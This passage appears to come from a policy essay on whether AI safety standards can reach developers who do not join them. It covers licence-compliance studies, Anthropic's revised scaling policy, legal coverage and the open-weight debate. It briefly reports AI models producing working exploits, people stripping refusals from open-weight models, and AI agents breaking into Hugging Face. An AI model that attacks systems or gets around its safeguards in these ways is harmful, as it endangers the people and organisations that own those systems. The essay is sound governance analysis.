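But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Open models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

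### Whether a licence travels with the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still attach conditions to them. A use-restricting licence lets people copy and alter the model as long as they don't use it for certain purposes, such as surveillance. Such licences commonly require people to include the same terms in any product they build with the model. In principle, an acceptable-use limit could then apply to people who have never dealt with the developer.

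Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked how often a model's licence terms carry over to software that uses it. They took about 9,100 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that used them. They analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model, then compared the software's licence with the model's. In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a piece of software, the software broke the model's licence. In most of these cases, the programmer had replaced a use-restricting licence with a permissive one, which allows almost any use. Only 0.4% of the software built on models with use-restricting licences kept the terms of those licences.

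The 35.5% figure depends on how one interprets the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues used the EU's table of compatible licences, which doesn't account for restrictions on use, the rate fell to 3.2%. They also compared licence labels, not what people did with the software. A programmer who leaves out a model's terms may never do anything those terms forbid, and a user who downloads the model from its original page may still be bound by them.

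The same group, Jewitt, Li and colleagues, got a similar result from a different sample in *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Applications kept the use-restricting label of the model they were built on 4.2% of the time. Of 321 licensed applications built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped its label. Programmers often neglect much milder duties too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that applications kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 links to a properly licensed model.

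No court appears to have enforced an AI licence's ban on harmful uses, though courts have enforced ordinary software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that a programmer could use copyright law to enforce the conditions on free software for model trains. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan court that treated a company's breach of a permissive licence as copyright infringement. But both cases concerned duties such as giving credit. It's also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, a developer might have to rely on contract law, which would be little help against someone who got the weights from a third party and never accepted the terms.

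A copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone planning to attack a hospital. The model's refusals won't reliably stop them either, because people who have its weights can remove its safeguards.

### How much risk the outsiders add

Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of enabling a disaster, and following a good standard would cut a developer's chance to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if no developer follows the standard and about 2% if all ten do.

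If seven of the ten developers join, the chance is 1 − (0.998⁷ × 0.98³), or about 7%, with most of it coming from the three outsiders. The standard still achieves about two-thirds of the reduction that full membership would.

The result changes if the outsiders are more or less dangerous than the members were before they joined.

| Yearly chance for each outsider | Why it might be this high or low | Total yearly risk with seven members |
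|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Its models are less capable | About 3% |
| 2% | It is just like the members before they joined | About 7% |
| 3% | People whom the members turn away use its models instead | About 10% |
| 4% | It publishes its weights, so it can't monitor users or withdraw the model | About 13% |

The lag makes the first row more plausible, but perhaps not for long. An outsider can stay six months behind the leaders and still become more dangerous every year, because the harm its model can do depends on that model's own capabilities. A standard for the leading companies would then mainly delay the danger. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. The delay helps only if they use it, for instance to find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them with an open model.

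### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Developers not bound by the standards also affect what bound developers are willing to promise. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

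Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company may achieve very little. In the example above, if one of the ten developers stopped and the rest carried on without the standard, the total risk would fall only from about 18% to 17%. Anthropic argues that a pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

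Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that some of the safeguards future models might need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond what one company could build alone.

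Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It said it would adopt stronger protections if other companies did, or if it had a clear lead.

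Critics still think Anthropic gave up something important. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company was basically abandoning hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments that it itself found reasonable. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They think that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company wouldn't have kept.

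Anthropic is probably right about the direct effect of pausing alone. But a pause by a leading company would also have been a costly and very public warning, which might have persuaded a government to act. Any developer can also use Anthropic's argument. If all ten developers in the example refuse to act until the others do, the risk stays at 18%, even though all of them might prefer 2%.

### Which rules reach which developer

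Consider four imaginary developers. The first is a large American company that has signed a voluntary safety standard, and the second is an equally large American company that hasn't. The third is a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's weights. The fourth is a three-person American firm that removes the refusals from the Chinese model and sells the result.

| Developer | Membership | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act as drafted | Tort law |
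|---|---|---|---|---|
| American signatory | Covers what it agreed to | Applies if its model is on the EU market | Applies if it exceeds the thresholds | Victims can sue and cite its promises |
| American non-member | No effect | Same as for the signatory | Same as for the signatory | Victims can sue and cite other developers' practices |
| Chinese open-weight laboratory | No effect | Applies if its model is on the EU market, but enforcement is difficult | Probably no effect if it trains with less computing power | Victims may sue but would struggle to collect any money |
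| Small modifier | No effect | Developer's duties usually apply only after very extensive retraining | Almost certainly no effect | Victims can sue if they can trace the harm, but the firm may have no money |

A large American company gains little legal freedom by refusing to sign, but the computing thresholds may not cover a Chinese laboratory at all. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little over half the level at which the EU Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes a systemic risk, and about a seventeenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for models that DeepSeek and Z.ai published in December 2025 are slightly lower. Newer models may have used more, but a laboratory can get within months of the leaders without crossing the American threshold. The European Commission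 can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, but this requires a separate decision.

Developers who make small changes to someone else's model are even harder to reach. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than that.

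### Levers on outsiders

Governments and private companies can put pressure on developers who haven't agreed to a standard. The most obvious way is to make market access depend on meeting it. Hassabis wants to eventually require every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, to pass his proposed body's tests before it is deployed in the United States. TechCentral points out that he didn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A ban would still stop most American businesses, such as banks, from using an untested model, because they have too much to lose. It would do little to stop a criminal from downloading the same model from a server abroad.

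The United States already restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. But the figures for Kimi K2.5 suggest that such restrictions, or licence checks at data centres, mostly delay a determined laboratory rather than stop it. They also become less effective once a model is published, unlike checks on DNA orders. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so an attacker willing to wait may not need a cloud company.

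Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, could refuse to list a powerful model until someone has tested it. They could also remove versions whose publishers advertise that they never refuse a request. An automatic warning about licence violations might help a lot. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that programmers could have fixed 86.4% of the licence violations between models and software by choosing a different licence, which suggests that many programmers were careless rather than defiant. Hosts can't do much about copies that people have already made, as Meta discovered when users reposted LLaMA.

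Insurers and government buyers mostly have power over the businesses that use models. An insurer could refuse to cover a medical software company that relies on an untested model, and a government could forbid its contractors to use one. This would make outsiders' models less profitable and give developers that want business customers a reason to join. It wouldn't affect a laboratory that gives its models away for prestige, or criminals, who don't seek government contracts.

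American and European rules cannot effectively bind a Chinese laboratory that has no foreign customers, but the Chinese government can, so the remaining option is an agreement between states. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman quoted by TechCentral, notes that international standards on money laundering and banking worked because countries faced real penalties for ignoring them. An AI agreement would need similar penalties. A ban on publishing the most dangerous model weights would at least be easier to monitor than a limit on secret research, because a model that anyone can download is hard to hide.

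Some in China are interested in cooperating. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that countries coordinate their governance of open models and check whether developers keep their safety commitments. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, though the report doesn't represent those companies' positions. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements in areas such as the governance of open-source AI, so many governments would have to build the means to carry out an agreement after signing it.

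### The case for leaving some developers outside

Supporters of open models question whether developers outside the standards should face the same limits as everyone else, because defenders need open models too. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to the developer, and that the developer can't later change or withdraw the model. An independent researcher who can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic can use an open-weight model without asking anybody. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more.

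Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks the argument for openness is overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox attacks support his point, since GLM-5.3 exploited the flaws before users had received the fixes. The argument is even weaker in biology, because human immune systems can't be updated overnight the way software can.

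It may already be too late to keep hacking abilities away from criminals. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, have reached this conclusion. If the agencies are right about today's models, governments should spend more on defence but could still try to delay the release of much more dangerous open models.

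The other objection is that binding rules protect companies that are already ahead. A $20 million safety assessment is a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. Countries that don't build frontier models also have reason to worry. South Africa's TechCentral observes that Hassabis's plan gives no African government a say in which models reach its market. An open-weight model lets people in Africa use advanced AI without permission from Washington.

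Proposals usually exempt small developers. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, Anthropic wants to spare smaller companies unnecessary burdens, and the FRONTIER Act would set size thresholds. But an exemption based only on size also covers a three-person firm that sells a model without refusals. It would be better to base the duty on what a model can do and use public money to pay for small developers' tests. A small firm with a tax chatbot would then have almost nothing to do, while a firm of the same size that wanted to release a model with Astra's hacking abilities would have to meet the same limit as OpenAI.
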